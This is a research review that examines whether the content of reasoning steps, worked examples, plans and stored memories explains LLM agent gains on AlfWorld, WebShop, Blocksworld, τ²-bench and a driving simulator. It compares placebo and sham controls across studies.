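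Two of these columns conflict with results that Verma and colleagues reported in 2024. The scores listed for GPT-4-0314 are the same as those they reported for GPT-4-0613, so it is unclear which release produced them. They also gave GPT-3.5-Instruct's ReAct score as 44.7%, not 50.7%. With the earlier score, ReAct would lead Act by less than one point on this model, which is one of the two that benefited from thoughts.

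The WebShop scores were too low to support firm conclusions. No model scored above 9% with any prompt, whereas Yao and colleagues had reported 40% for ReAct with PaLM. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the low scores arose because their randomly chosen requests had less in common with the worked example. In the main results, the placebo scored within two points of ReAct for every model.

Llama was the only model that scored higher on WebShop with ReAct than with Act, at 3.16% against 1.44%. It scored 2.04% with the placebo, which kept about a third of the gain, but the whole gain was only about nine purchases in 500. The scores were also unstable. GPT-4o scored 4.64% with Act and 2.24% with ReAct in the main results, but 8% and 4% in an additional experiment, also with 500 requests.

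### The argument that content doesn't matter

Bhambri and colleagues try to rule out two explanations that they say ReAct gives for its success, the mixing of thoughts with actions and the guidance in those thoughts. If the mixing mattered, an agent should do worse when all the thoughts come at the start. But every OpenAI model did better, and Claude's score fell by only about 7 points.

They then consider whether the guidance in the thoughts explains the gains. A ReAct thought usually names the next step, an explanation of a past mistake gives weaker guidance, and a placebo gives none. If guidance were the source of the gains, scores should fall with the explanations and fall much further with the placebo. But GPT-3.5-Turbo and both releases of GPT-4 did better with either the explanations or the placebo than with ReAct's own thoughts. The researchers accept that Claude did worse with the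 placebo, but note that it did about as well with the explanations as with ReAct's thoughts. They also take the small effect of reversing the order of the sentences as a sign that the models weren't using the thoughts, although the order might matter just as little to the performance of a model that did use them.

The remaining explanation is that the worked examples resemble the game. Scores fell to single digits when both examples came from a different type of task. The researchers conclude that the agent mostly retrieves and adapts a similar solution from its prompt, and they advise developers not to put effort into writing detailed thoughts for each problem.

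The published paper says that the two failure versions improved the GPT models' performance, but this no longer matches its table for GPT-3.5-Instruct. Compared with the 2024 ReAct score of 44.7%, that model did slightly better with the failures and equally well with the explanations. Compared with the published ReAct score of 50.7%, it did worse with both.

### Which models had a gain to explain

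A larger weakness of the argument is that it compares each version only with ReAct. The original claim for ReAct was that thoughts raise an agent's score above what it achieves without them, so the comparison also has to include Act, which omits the thoughts. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 34.3% of games with Act and 27.6% with ReAct. GPT-4-0613 solved 70% with Act and only 26.7% with ReAct. Because both models did worse with real thoughts, a placebo that scores as well as ReAct shows only that neither helps.

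GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude 3 Opus are the only models in the table that did better with ReAct than with Act. Bhambri and colleagues mention this pattern but don't examine the placebo's effect on these two models separately. The next table shows that effect as the retained share defined earlier (1 means the placebo kept all of ReAct's gain over Act, and 0 means it kept none).

| Version | GPT-3.5-Instruct | Claude 3 Opus |
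|---|---|---|
| Gathered thoughts | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Anonymized thoughts | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Reversed order | −0.2 | 0.5 |
| Placebo | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Failures with explanations | 0.1 | −1.0 |

With the placebo, both models lost the entire gain and performed worse than Act. This result would be expected if the agent had been using the information in the thoughts, and is hard to reconcile with the idea that any text in the same position works equally well. Explanations of past mistakes also kept little or none of the gain, even though they are about the task, which suggests that a thought has to help with the next step.

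The evidence for this interpretation is weak. ReAct's lead over Act was about nine games out of 134 for GPT-3.5-Instruct and eight out of 60 for Claude. The placebo was also shorter than the real thoughts, so the extra computation that longer thoughts allow could explain some of the difference between them. But the result is consistent with the ReAct-IM experiment, in which PaLM did worse when its thoughts mostly repeated the goal. Bhambri and colleagues do not discuss that experiment.

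GPT-4-0613 shows a different pattern. It solved at least 60% of games with the two prompts that contained no thoughts (Act and the failures) and at most 40% with the six that contained them. Whether the prompt contained thoughts mattered much more than whether those thoughts gave the next step, explained a mistake or contained nothing useful. For this model, Bhambri and colleagues are right that the content of the thoughts mattered little, but including thoughts came with a large drop in performance, which needs explaining.

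### One thought at the start

The result for gathered thoughts is the strongest part of the paper's case, and it is more convincing when Act is included in the comparison. A single long thought at the start beat Act by 12 points with GPT-3.5-Turbo, 18 with GPT-3.5-Instruct and 7 with Claude. Thoughts could therefore help all three models, including one that ReAct had made worse. For at least the two GPT-3.5 models, the thoughts did not need to be spread through the game.

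*ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) found something similar with other models. It compared ReAct with an agent that planned only at its first step and then issued commands without further thoughts. On AlfWorld, GPT-4o solved 85.8% of games with a single plan and 85.1% with ReAct. GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, solved 59.0% with a single plan and 53.0% with ReAct. But on ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on only 14.7% of tasks with a single plan, compared with 27.5% with ReAct. The researchers think weaker models have trouble remembering and following a plan they made many steps earlier.

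The anonymized version also tests the effect of content, because it keeps the single thought and its general procedure but removes the names. The three models that benefited from the gathered thoughts all did worse without the names, losing about half to two-thirds of their gain over Act. Bhambri and colleagues' explanation is that thoughts about specific objects and places give the model more useful information. This is sensible but hard to reconcile with their conclusion that content has little effect. The anonymized thought is also somewhat shorter, because it omits the list of likely places, so some of the loss could again come from its length.

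### When the actions change too

Bhambri and colleagues treat the failure version as a test of what thoughts contain, but the prompt they print for it has no thoughts. It is the Act example with two failed commands added. In the apple example, the player tries to close a cabinet while standing at the fridge and later tries to put down an apple without having picked it up. Any difference between this version and ReAct could come from removing the thoughts or from adding the mistakes.

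Act is a fairer comparison because the main difference is then the failed commands. They raised the score by 9 points for GPT-3.5-Turbo, 3 for GPT-3.5-Instruct and 10 for Claude, and lowered it by 10 for GPT-4-0613. The researchers suggest that seeing mistakes helps the agent avoid similar ones. The examples may also show the agent how to recover. ReAct's examples contain no failed commands, so they never show a player who gets "Nothing happens" and then tries something else. An Act agent stuck repeating a failed command, as in the knife game, might have benefited from seeing that.

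The printed prompts for the two failure versions contain the same commands, but one adds explanatory thoughts. All five models did worse with the thoughts. The drop was about 2 points for each of the GPT-3.5 models, 13 for GPT-4-0314 and 23 for both GPT-4-0613 and Claude. A true statement about the task can therefore make an agent perform worse if it appears as a thought. The result doesn't show why, because the added thoughts changed both what the agent read and what it went on to write.

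### Agents copy the thoughts they see

Changing the worked examples also changes the agent's own thoughts, because the agent imitates what it reads. Bhambri and colleagues found this in all their experiments. The agent wrote no thoughts when the example had none, and when the example had a single long thought at the start, the agent did the same, often in nearly the same words.

One example is a game in which the agent has to put a pencil on a shelf. With ReAct's prompt, the agent found the pencil, went to an empty shelf, and wrote that it needed a different shelf because this one was empty. It then rejected the next shelf because it had a mug on it. After many more thoughts, it was considering a desk instead, and it failed. With the gathered prompt, it wrote out the whole plan once and succeeded. With the anonymized prompt, it planned to find "the object" and put it in "the desired location",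 and also succeeded. With the explanation prompt, it wrote "Nothing happens because I am not at shelf 1" and eventually succeeded.

This is only one game, but it shows how thoughts could make an agent perform worse. With each new thought, the agent could misunderstand the situation and act on that misunderstanding. In the gathered version it had only one chance to do so, which may be why that version did much better than ReAct with most of the models.

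Copying also limits what we can conclude from the placebo. The paper has no sample of what an agent wrote after reading placebo examples, but the agent probably repeated the line about taking a deep breath. If so, it lost both the useful thoughts in its examples and those it would have written itself, and either loss could explain its lower score. By contrast, in the math experiments by Wang and colleagues, the model still wrote mostly coherent reasoning after reading examples with invalid reasoning. Separating the effects of the two losses would require an agent that reads placebo thoughts and writes real ones, or the reverse.

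### Invalid commands after a thought

Bhambri and colleagues also counted how often the agent followed a thought with an invalid command, one the game could not carry out. This happened 40% of the time with GPT-3.5-Instruct, 80% with GPT-3.5-Turbo and 90% with Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in the Claude 3 family. They take this as evidence that the models cannot act on their thoughts.

The figures are hard to interpret without knowing how often commands were invalid when no thought came before them. An agent might also write an invalid command because it faithfully followed a bad thought. Haiku's figure probably has little to do with reasoning, since the paper reports elsewhere that the model couldn't format commands correctly in any of the games.

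Kim and colleagues found more direct evidence that the content of a thought can influence the next command. They paused an AlfWorld game in which the agent, running on Llama 3.1 8B, had to heat an apple and had just opened the microwave. They inserted different thoughts and measured the probability of each possible command. With no thought, the model already favored heating the apple. A relevant thought made that command more likely, while wrong or conflicting thoughts made unsuitable commands more likely. The test covered only one moment in one game.

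### Evidence from newer models

More recent experiments with newer models have found clearer gains from thoughts on AlfWorld. *Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) compared ReAct with an agent prompted with the same worked example without its thoughts. For one type of task, this was again the spray bottle example. Across the 134 games, including the thoughts raised the score from 69.4% to 81.3% with Qwen3.5-9B, from 67.2% to 85.1% with GPT-4o, and from 71.6% to 84.3% with DeepSeek-V3.2.

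Liu and colleagues used a different setup from the earlier study. They gave the agent one worked example instead of two and told it to write a thought before every command, whereas the original ReAct agent decided when to think. Such details can greatly affect the result. GPT-4o scored zero on AlfWorld for Bhambri and colleagues, but 85.1% with ReAct for both Liu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. Without thoughts, it scored 67.2% in Liu and colleagues' study and 76.1% in Kim and colleagues', so the gain from thoughts was about twice as large in the first study.

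Formatting errors can still make a comparison misleading. *Embodied Task Planning via Graph-Informed Action Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that ReAct solved 61% of AlfWorld games with Qwen3-235B but gave no usable results with Gemini 2.5 Flash or DeepSeek-R1, which kept writing commands that the game didn't recognize. A researcher who scored those runs as ordinary failures could easily conclude that the thoughts were useless.

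Kim and colleagues also varied the content of the thoughts with ReflAct, a method that asks the agent to reflect on its current state in relation to the goal. In the spray-bottle example, the player now notes that they are at cabinet 2, have found the bottle, and are closer to putting it on the toilet, instead of thinking about taking the bottle next. With this change, GPT-4o's score rose from 85.1% to 93.3%, and Llama 3.1 8B's rose from 29.1% to 60.5%.

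To find out which part of the reflection helped, they had the Llama agent write simpler thoughts. It solved 21.6% of games without any thoughts, 20.9% when it stated only the goal, and 28.4% when it stated only its current state. Stating only the goal thus removed all of ReAct's gain for this model, much as the placebo did for GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude. When the agent stated both the goal and its state and then reasoned about the next action, it solved 39.6%, still well short of its score with full reflection.

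These versions differed in length and in the instructions that asked for them, as well as in content. The benefit of reflection also depended on the task. Liu and colleagues found that ReflAct beat ReAct on AlfWorld with all three models they tested. But on the harder part of AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated phone apps, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 56.1% with ReAct and 48.7% with ReflAct.

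A limited search found no reviewer comments on the study by Bhambri and colleagues, no reply from ReAct's creators, and no placebo test of ReAct on models from 2025 or 2026. Without such a test, it is unclear how much of the gain that Liu and colleagues measured depends on the content of the thoughts. AppWorld might be a better benchmark for this test than AlfWorld, because the gain there can be much larger. On AppWorld's standard tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 17.9% of the time without thoughts and 48.8% with ReAct.

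## Changing which worked examples the agent sees

Bhambri and colleagues claim that ReAct's scores come from how closely the worked examples resemble the game. To test this, they kept ReAct's style of thoughts and changed the examples. When both examples came from another type of game, no model solved more than 6.6% of the games. But for most types of game, this swap also removed the only demonstration of a command the agent needed, so the drop in scores may have little to do with reasoning.

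### Six changes to the examples

In one of the original examples, a player looks for an apple in eight places, finds it in the garbage can and puts it on a side table. Three of the changes keep the type of task and alter the details:

- **Synonyms:** The examples use new names for 36 objects and places, so the fridge becomes a refrigerator. The agent's own game keeps the old names.
- **Altered details:** The player makes pointless repeat visits, and the goal locations differ from those in the test games.
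- **Optimal path:** The player goes straight to the garbage can, as if they already knew where the apple was.

The other three changes bring in other types of task. The agent sees one mismatched example and one matching example, two mismatched examples, or six examples that cover every type. These are the percentages of AlfWorld games that each model solved:

| Examples | GPT-3.5-Turbo (134 games) | GPT-3.5-Instruct (134 games) | GPT-4-0314 (60 games) | GPT-4-0613 (60 games) | Claude 3 Opus (60 games) |
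|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act, two matching | 34.3 | 44 | not given | 70 | 43.3 |
| ReAct, two matching | 27.6 | 50.7 | 23.3 | 26.7 | 56.6 |
| Synonyms | 1.6 | 47.6 | 13.3 | 10 | 50 |
| Altered details | 30 | 42.5 | 23.3 | 20 | 46.6 |
| Optimal path | 20.1 | 39.5 | 50 | 53.3 | 43.3 |
| All six types | 32 | prompt too long | 23.3 | 23.3 | 50 |
| One mismatched | 28.3 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 20 | 60 |
| Two mismatched | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.6 |

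### Same task, different details

Bhambri and colleagues rank the synonym examples as the closest to the originals, followed by the altered details and then the optimal path. If resemblance drives performance, scores should fall in that order. Scores for GPT-3.5-Instruct and Claude did, though only by three to seven points at each step. For GPT-3.5-Instruct, this pattern depends on the baseline, because the synonym examples scored slightly above the lower ReAct score that Verma and colleagues reported.

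The other models' results did not follow the predicted order. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved only about two games with the synonyms, supposedly the mildest change. Both releases of GPT-4 did about twice as well with the optimal path as with the original examples.

A mistake in the prompt may explain much of the synonym result. In the example that Bhambri and colleagues print, "open refrigerator 1" appears as "oballpointpen refrigerator 1", apparently because a program replaced "pen" with "ballpointpen" even inside other words. Similarly, "potato" became "saucepanato". An agent that copied the garbled command would get "Nothing happens" and could not look inside a closed fridge or cabinet. Claude and GPT-3.5-Instruct evidently coped with this, but the other models' low scores are poor evidence that ordinary synonyms confuse them.

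The optimal path removes something more useful, a demonstration of how to keep searching when the first place is empty. Bhambri and colleagues argue that removing it should not matter to an agent that reasons. Three models did worse without it, by about 8 to 13 points, which fits the idea that they were copying the search. Bhambri and colleagues don't explain why GPT-4 gained about 27 points. Perhaps the long searches in the original examples encouraged it to keep searching when it should have moved on. GPT-4-0613 had earlier done badly whenever its examples contained thoughts, but the optimal examples contain thoughts too, so thoughts alone cannot explain its low scores.

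### One mismatched example

Replacing one of the two examples lowered performance far less than replacing both. GPT-3.5-Turbo solved 38 games instead of 37, and Claude solved 36 instead of 34. Each release of GPT-4 solved four fewer games out of 60. Bhambri and colleagues' table shows a large drop only for GPT-3.5-Instruct, from 50.7% to 17.9%, although they describe a significant reduction across the models.

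The prompt with all six types also made little difference to the four models that could process it. In both cases, the matching example came last, just before the agent's own game. GPT-3.5-Turbo did better with the matching example at the end of the six than at the beginning or in the middle. One matching example close to the game was apparently enough for most of these models.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's ReAct score may have held up only because it was already low, since ReAct's thoughts had reduced it below the model's Act score. The model did much better when the thoughts were gathered at the start, but in that setup one mismatched example cut its score from 46.6% to 28.3%.

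### The command that disappeared

ReAct's prompt doesn't list the game's commands, so the agent has to learn them from the examples. The commands require a particular wording, such as "clean lettuce 1 with sinkbasin 1". The original code, which Yao published in *ReAct Prompting* (2023), matches the examples to the type of game, so the agent sees every command it needs.

Bhambri and colleagues instead gave each type of game two examples of one other type. Comparing their assignments with the commands in the examples shows what the agent lost:

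| Type of game | Type of both examples | Needed command with no demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Put an object somewhere | Examine under a lamp | put |
| Clean, then put | Cool, then put | clean |
| Heat, then put | Put | heat |
| Cool, then put | Put two objects | cool |
| Examine under a lamp | Clean, then put | use |
| Put two objects | Heat, then put | none |

Only the games with two objects keep a demonstration of every command the agent needs. In a "put" game, the agent sees a player pick up an object and turn on a lamp. *Towards Autonomous Agents* (2024) reprints part of such an example, with the command "use desklamp 1". The player never puts anything down, so the agent has to guess a command such as "put pencil 1 in/on shelf 1", including the odd "in/on". Other missing commands are easier to guess. An agent that has seen a player cool a tomato with the fridge might work out how to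 clean a knife with the sink.

The missing commands can't explain the whole collapse. The agent had seen every command needed for the ten two-object games in the sample of 60, so it could have scored 16.7% without guessing any missing commands. Claude solved four of the 60 games, GPT-4-0613 solved two, and GPT-4-0314 solved none.

Bhambri and colleagues also print the agent's thoughts from the pencil game after it had read two "examine" examples. The agent found the pencil and correctly planned to put it on a shelf. It then considered one shelf after another, and later wrote that no household members were available to assist it. It had failed in much the same way with ReAct's original examples, which do show the "put" command, so not knowing how to phrase the command may not explain the failure.

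### Two tests that keep the commands

Two smaller tests with GPT-3.5-Instruct avoid the problem of missing commands. In the first, the agent saw examples of putting one object somewhere, then had to put two objects somewhere. It only had to repeat the procedure, without needing new commands, but its success rate fell from 52% to 9%. In the second, the agent saw examples of heating an object and putting it somewhere, then had to do the same task without the heating step. Its success rate fell from 18% to 0%, even though it only had to leave out a step.

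The drop from 52% to 9% is the best evidence in the paper that resemblance matters. An agent that had learned the procedure should have been able to carry it out twice. But the test covers only one model, and Bhambri and colleagues do not give the number of games. The starting scores are also puzzling because, if they come from matching examples, as seems likely, the agent did much better with two objects (52%) than with one (18%), although the task with one object should be easier.

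Even these tests change the thoughts and the actions together. An example with one object contains neither the actions for a second object nor a thought about what to do once the first is in place. The agent's score would fall whether it had been copying the actions or relying on the thoughts to identify the next step.

### Two missing controls

Giving the agent mismatched examples without thoughts could separate these explanations. If the Act agent's score also collapsed, the cause would be the mismatched actions or the missing commands, and we would learn little about the thoughts. If Act's score fell less than ReAct's, the mismatched thoughts would probably be misleading the agent. One result suggests that the thoughts make some difference. With two mismatched examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 10.4% when the thoughts came at the start and 1.6% when they were spread through the game, although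 the actions were presumably the same.

The other missing control is to give the agent mismatched examples and a list of commands. If its score recovered, the missing commands would be the likely cause of the collapse. If it stayed near zero, the case for resemblance would be much stronger. Such a list is easy to write. *Exploring the Necessity of Reasoning in LLM-based Agent Scenarios* (2025) includes an AlfWorld prompt that lists twelve commands before its examples. The prompt also tells the agent to use "move" because the paper's version of the game does not support "put". An agent that copied the commands in ReAct's original examples would fail in that version, however well it reasoned.

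### Teaching a procedure in Blocksworld

Research on Blocksworld, another planning task, comes closer to separating the examples from the reasoning in them. The model has to rearrange blocks into a given stack or set of stacks, moving one block at a time. *Chain of Thoughtlessness?* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) used this task to test whether language models can learn a general procedure from worked examples. The prompt explained all four actions and the rules in plain English, so changing the examples could not hide a command from the model. But the model wrote its whole plan without seeing the result of any action, so it was not working as an agent.

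The reasoning in the worked examples varied in generality. The most general kind, which would suit any planning problem, describes the state of the blocks before and after each action and explains why the action is allowed. A second kind gives a procedure for solving any Blocksworld problem by moving every block to the table and then rebuilding. A third covers only problems where all the blocks start on the table and the goal is a single stack. The narrowest covers only stacks in alphabetical order.

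The next table gives the percentage of 261 problems that each model solved. In every problem, the blocks started on the table and the goal was a single stack.

| Prompt | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 19.1 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| No examples, "let's think step by step" | 21.0 | 10.3 | 5.0 |
| General examples, no reasoning | 13.7 | 16.4 | 6.1 |
| Reasoning about the state before and after each action | 15.3 | 4.6 | 6.9 |
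| Reasoning that unstacks everything and rebuilds | 37.1 | 37.1 | 51.3 |
| Single-stack examples, no reasoning | 18.0 | 15.7 | 8.8 |
| Single-stack examples with reasoning | 40.6 | 24.5 | 59.3 |

In tests by Stechly and colleagues, the prompt with a procedure for any Blocksworld problem kept about 85% of the single-stack prompt's gain over no examples on both GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo. On Claude, it did better than the single-stack prompt. Stechly and colleagues nonetheless conclude that reasoning in examples helps only when it is highly specific to the problem. Their scores contradict their statement that only the most specific prompt came anywhere near the full improvement.

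Without reasoning, switching from general examples to single-stack examples, which resemble the test problems more closely, changed each model's score by less than five points. Adding reasoning to the single-stack examples raised GPT-4 from 8.8% to 59.3%. The actions in the examples must have been nearly the same with and without reasoning, because a problem of this kind has only one sensible plan. Lengthy reasoning about states barely helped GPT-4 and made the other two models worse than they were with no examples, so extra text was not enough. The improvement seems to have come from a usable procedure. These results are stronger evidence for the importance of content than anything in the AlfWorld experiments.

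The models learned only a limited amount from the procedure. The examples had stacks of two or three blocks, while the test problems had between three and 20. Accuracy dropped steeply with every prompt as the stacks grew. GPT-4 averaged 59.3%, so it probably solved many stacks taller than those in the examples, but a model that had fully learned the procedure could have kept adding blocks until the stack was finished.

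Small errors that build up over a long plan could also produce this decline. Stechly and colleagues checked for this separately by having GPT-4-Turbo simplify long arithmetic expressions. The model got every possible single step right when it saw the steps one at a time, but its accuracy still fell quickly as the expressions grew. They infer that the model had not learned the procedure, though it may have known the procedure and lost its place in the longer expressions.

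### Blocksworld since 2025

These results come from models of 2023 and early 2024 and are now mainly of historical interest. *LLMs Can Plan Only If We Tell Them* (January 2025) still found that leading models copied the style of worked planning examples but often failed to reach a correct solution. The newest models do far better. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set 45 new Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks. In the updated results, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 34 and GPT-5 solved 21, while the best of three conventional planning programs solved 29. GPT-4.1 solved three and GPT-3.5 solved none.

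Their prompt is close to the second control that the AlfWorld study lacked. It defined every action in a formal planning language, but its two examples came from other planning tasks, Gripper and Logistics. Gemini 3.1 Pro therefore did not need examples resembling the problem, at least when given a full description of the actions. GPT-4.1 failed almost completely with the same prompt, so the improvement came from the model.

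Newer models may depend less on the prompt to teach them a procedure because they can already use one. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often moved all the blocks to the table and rebuilt the stacks, the procedure that Stechly and colleagues had tried to teach. It still solved 31 of the 45 problems when random strings replaced every meaningful name. Its reasoning often identified the puzzle as Blocksworld anyway, so familiarity may have helped. This was also a fairer test of renaming than the AlfWorld synonyms because the new names were consistent throughout the prompt.

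The size and structure of a problem still affect these models. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules and a single worked example. In one set of problems, the model had to collect between 4 and 220 blocks from separate towers and stack them. It found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 of these blocks, but solved only about 58% of the set. When each tower held two of the needed blocks, the model solved a similar share, but its plans were typically 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that it had an efficient procedure for the simpler arrangement and fell back on a less efficient one when that failed.

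## Comparing supplied plans and past experience with sham text

Rewriting the thoughts in worked examples also changes the thoughts the agent then writes. Supplied plans and notes are easier to test because researchers can swap their text without changing the examples.

As with thoughts, comparing an agent's performance with and without the guidance shows whether adding the text helps, but not whether the advice in it helps. In a driving simulator discussed below, about a thousand tokens of irrelevant filler raised the share of drives without a collision from 51% to 80%. A researcher who saw the same gain after adding driving tips would probably have attributed it to the advice.

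A sham text keeps the length and format of the real guidance but removes its useful content. Comparing an agent's performance with each text gives a better estimate of what the content adds than comparing the real guidance with no text. Researchers should also compare the sham with no text, because a sham that confuses the agent makes the real guidance look better than it is.

### Retail plans and shuffled words

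Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) made both comparisons in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, using τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service. In its retail tasks, the agent talks to a customer, looks up accounts and orders, and makes changes such as refunds and exchanges. The benchmark scores the outcome, so an agent gets no credit for just saying it has finished.

In one task, a customer wants to exchange a water bottle and a desk lamp. Under the researchers' plan, the agent should identify the customer, open the order, find a larger bottle and a brighter lamp, present both exchanges and wait for confirmation before making them. The plan and the sham are both 95 words long, but the sham consists of words from the store's policy in random order. Each has the same task-plan label and is added to the prompt when the agent handles the customer's first message.

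The researchers paired each run that had a plan with a sham run that used the same model on the same task and had the same repetition number. They then averaged the difference over all N pairs:

effect = (1/N) × Σ (Y_plan − Y_sham)

where Y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. A pair counts as 1 if only the run with the plan succeeded, −1 if only the sham run did, and 0 if they had the same result. Matching the model and the task prevents an excess of hard tasks or weak models on one side from distorting the comparison. The repetition number only lines up the records. The paired runs did not necessarily share any random choices, so luck can still separate them.

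The main analysis had 265 pairs, from four models and 23 tasks with up to three repetitions each. The plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points over the sham text, a net gain of 19 successes. The 90% interval runs from 1.15 to 13.36 points. The researchers calculated it by randomly resampling the 23 tasks 5,000 times, keeping each task's runs together because they are not independent.

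Agents scored 1.89 points higher with the sham text than with no added text, with an interval from −3.45 to 7.09. The shuffled words did no obvious harm on average, though the interval doesn't rule out a small amount. Together, the estimates imply that the plans raised scores by about 9 points over no added text, and the sham text by roughly a fifth as much.

In 25 of the pairs, the customer ended at least one conversation before the agent received its text, and those runs all failed. Excluding these pairs barely changes the result, which becomes 7.50 points.

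The plans may have contained more than planning. The plan for the exchange task also includes the order of preference for the lamp's power source (AC adapter, then batteries, then USB) and the possibility that the customer will revise the request. An agent would normally learn these details during the conversation. Zhang and colleagues wrote the plans by hand and did not record everything the writer had seen. Their software checked for long passages copied from the hidden parts of the task, but this check would not catch a paraphrase. The gain is good evidence that agents used the information in the plans, but a developer who writes plans before meeting the customer might see a smaller gain.

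The sham is also unreadable, so it differs from the plan in more than its advice. A readable plan for a different customer would be a stricter control. If that plan worked nearly as well as the correct one, the agents mainly needed a reminder of how to handle a retail request.

### Differences between models and tasks

The average hides large differences between models. The table gives each model's success rate without added text, followed by differences in percentage points. Each comparison uses its own set of matched runs, so the columns do not always add up exactly.

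| Model | Success with no text | Sham minus nothing | Plan minus nothing | Plan minus sham | Own plan minus nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.3% | −4.5 | +10.3 | +13.4 | 0.0 |
| Doubao Pro | 52.2% | +7.2 | +11.6 | +4.3 | +7.2 |
| Kimi 32k | 11.6% | +7.2 | +5.8 | −1.4 | 0.0 |
| Qwen Turbo | 10.2% | −3.4 | +8.5 | +13.3 | +15.5 |

Kimi shows why an empty prompt is not enough. The plan raised its success rate by 5.8 points, which looks like a modest benefit from planning, but the shuffled words raised it by 7.2. With DeepSeek and Qwen the sham may have caused the opposite problem. Their scores fell slightly with the shuffled words, so the gap between plan and sham overstates what they gained over having no text. These are differences of a few runs in about 60 or 70, however, and none of the models' gains over the sham was statistically significant once the researchers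 corrected for testing five models. (The fifth, from MiniMax, failed every matched run with either text, and they left it out of the average.)

Another set of runs, with six models and 16 tasks, gave similar overall results. Agents succeeded 48.1% of the time with plans, 38.3% with sham text and 37.9% with neither. Claude Haiku was an exception, failing all 11 of its runs without added text but succeeding in five of 12 with shuffled words and seven of 12 with real plans.

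The plans helped most on longer tasks. They outperformed the sham text by 13.0 points on tasks that needed more than the median of four steps, and by 2.1 points on the rest. The researchers also split the tasks by the number of tools and by a measure of how far steps depend on one another, but both splits produced exactly the same two groups, so this counts as one finding. Longer tasks give an agent more chances to skip a step, and they may also give whoever writes the plan more chances to reveal something useful.

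Each model was also tested with a plan it wrote itself before starting. Qwen did 17 points better with its own plan than with the sham, and about as well as with the researchers' plan. The other three models showed little or no clear gain from their own plans. Qwen's plan could not contain facts about the customer that the model hadn't yet seen, so such facts can't explain its gain. Writing the plan may have helped Qwen use what it already knew, or may simply have given it more computation. Comparing the plan with the sham can't separate these explanations, because the model writes its own plan in an additional call but only reads the sham.

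### Past episodes and the lessons drawn from them

Some agents keep text from earlier attempts and read it before a new task. The text can be a record of one attempt, with every observation and action, or a short lesson that a model has drawn from several attempts. In January 2026, a research team tested whether agents depend on the content of each kind by altering the records and the lessons separately, using four existing memory systems and a range of models.

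They altered the records by deleting everything but the introductory line, shuffling the steps, or substituting records of unrelated tasks. They altered the lessons by deleting everything but the introductory line, corrupting some of the words, substituting irrelevant statements such as "Art expresses human creativity and emotion", or filling the space with symbols. They also removed each kind of text completely, including the introductory line.

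The difference was very large on AlfWorld, the household game. A team of agents running on Qwen3-235B with one of the memory systems solved 78.4% of the 134 games. Replacing the reference records, which people had collected in advance, with irrelevant ones lowered this to 47.8%, or 41 fewer games. Deleting the content of records from the agents' own earlier attempts reduced the number solved by nine, and replacing the lessons with symbols reduced it by one.

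A second memory system, ExpeL, showed the same general pattern on AlfWorld and the shopping benchmark WebShop, with both GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B. Altering the records hurt performance more than altering the lessons, which had weak or inconsistent effects. Larger models did not rely more on the lessons, even though in ExpeL the same model writes and reads them.

One reason is that the records also serve as worked examples. On AlfWorld, ExpeL gives the agent up to two successful records of similar tasks, which show the wording of commands as well as a complete solution. Removing them may therefore take away the agent's only demonstration of a command it needs, as happened with Bhambri and colleagues' mismatched examples. The agents clearly depended on the records, but perhaps more for the wording of commands than for the experience.

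The lessons offered much less. One published lesson is to look up an exact name when search results are ambiguous, which a capable model would probably do anyway. The corrupted version garbles a few words but leaves most of the advice legible, so a steady score with it is weak evidence that the agent ignored the lesson. The symbols are a better test because they contain no advice.

The records might also have masked the effect of the lessons, so the team tested a third system, ReasoningBank, which supplies only lessons. On WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four sites tested. But corrupted lessons, irrelevant lessons and meaningless symbols did about as well as real lessons. If the team had compared real lessons only with an empty prompt, the gain would have seemed to come from what the lessons said.

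Even so, the agents sometimes acted on the content of the lessons. In one task where an agent succeeded without lessons and failed with them, a customer asked how much refund to expect for an order cancelled in 2022. The agent with lessons recalled advice not to open an order's details when the total was already visible. It reported the visible total of $2,126.32 and failed because its answer was incomplete. Without lessons, the agent opened an order's details, gave a total of $365.42 with the shipping fee listed separately, and succeeded. Lessons can therefore help in some episodes and do harm in others even when the average doesn't change.

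The effect of altering the text also depends on the task. On a set of questions that require combining several facts, Qwen3-32B answered 62% correctly with ExpeL's records and lessons intact, and 63% to 65% with the altered versions. The model probably already knew most of what it needed, so neither the intact nor the altered text could help much.

### Filler in a driving simulator

*When Does Experience Memory Help Closed-Loop LLM Driving Agents?* (Jia and Li, 2026) tested memory on a task where the agent's mistakes cause crashes. The agent, running on GPT-4o-mini, controls a simulated car as traffic merges onto a highway. Once a second, it chooses an action such as speeding up, slowing down or changing lanes. It fills its memory during eight practice drives. The researchers then freeze the memory and test the agent on 100 new drives.

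They built two main memory systems. One, their own version of the earlier driving agent DiLu, retrieves past situations whose descriptions resemble the current one. The other, TG-Mem, stores each situation as a graph of vehicles, lanes and their changes over time. The agent avoided collisions on 51% of drives with no memory, 67% with the DiLu version and 66% with TG-Mem. Without another control, past experience appears to add about 15 percentage points.

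The researchers then gave the agent openly irrelevant filler with no driving advice, and it avoided collisions on 80% of drives, significantly more than with either memory. The four fillers they tried scored between 59% and 80%. The memories beat the weakest filler, so the finding is only that no retrieval design beat the best one.

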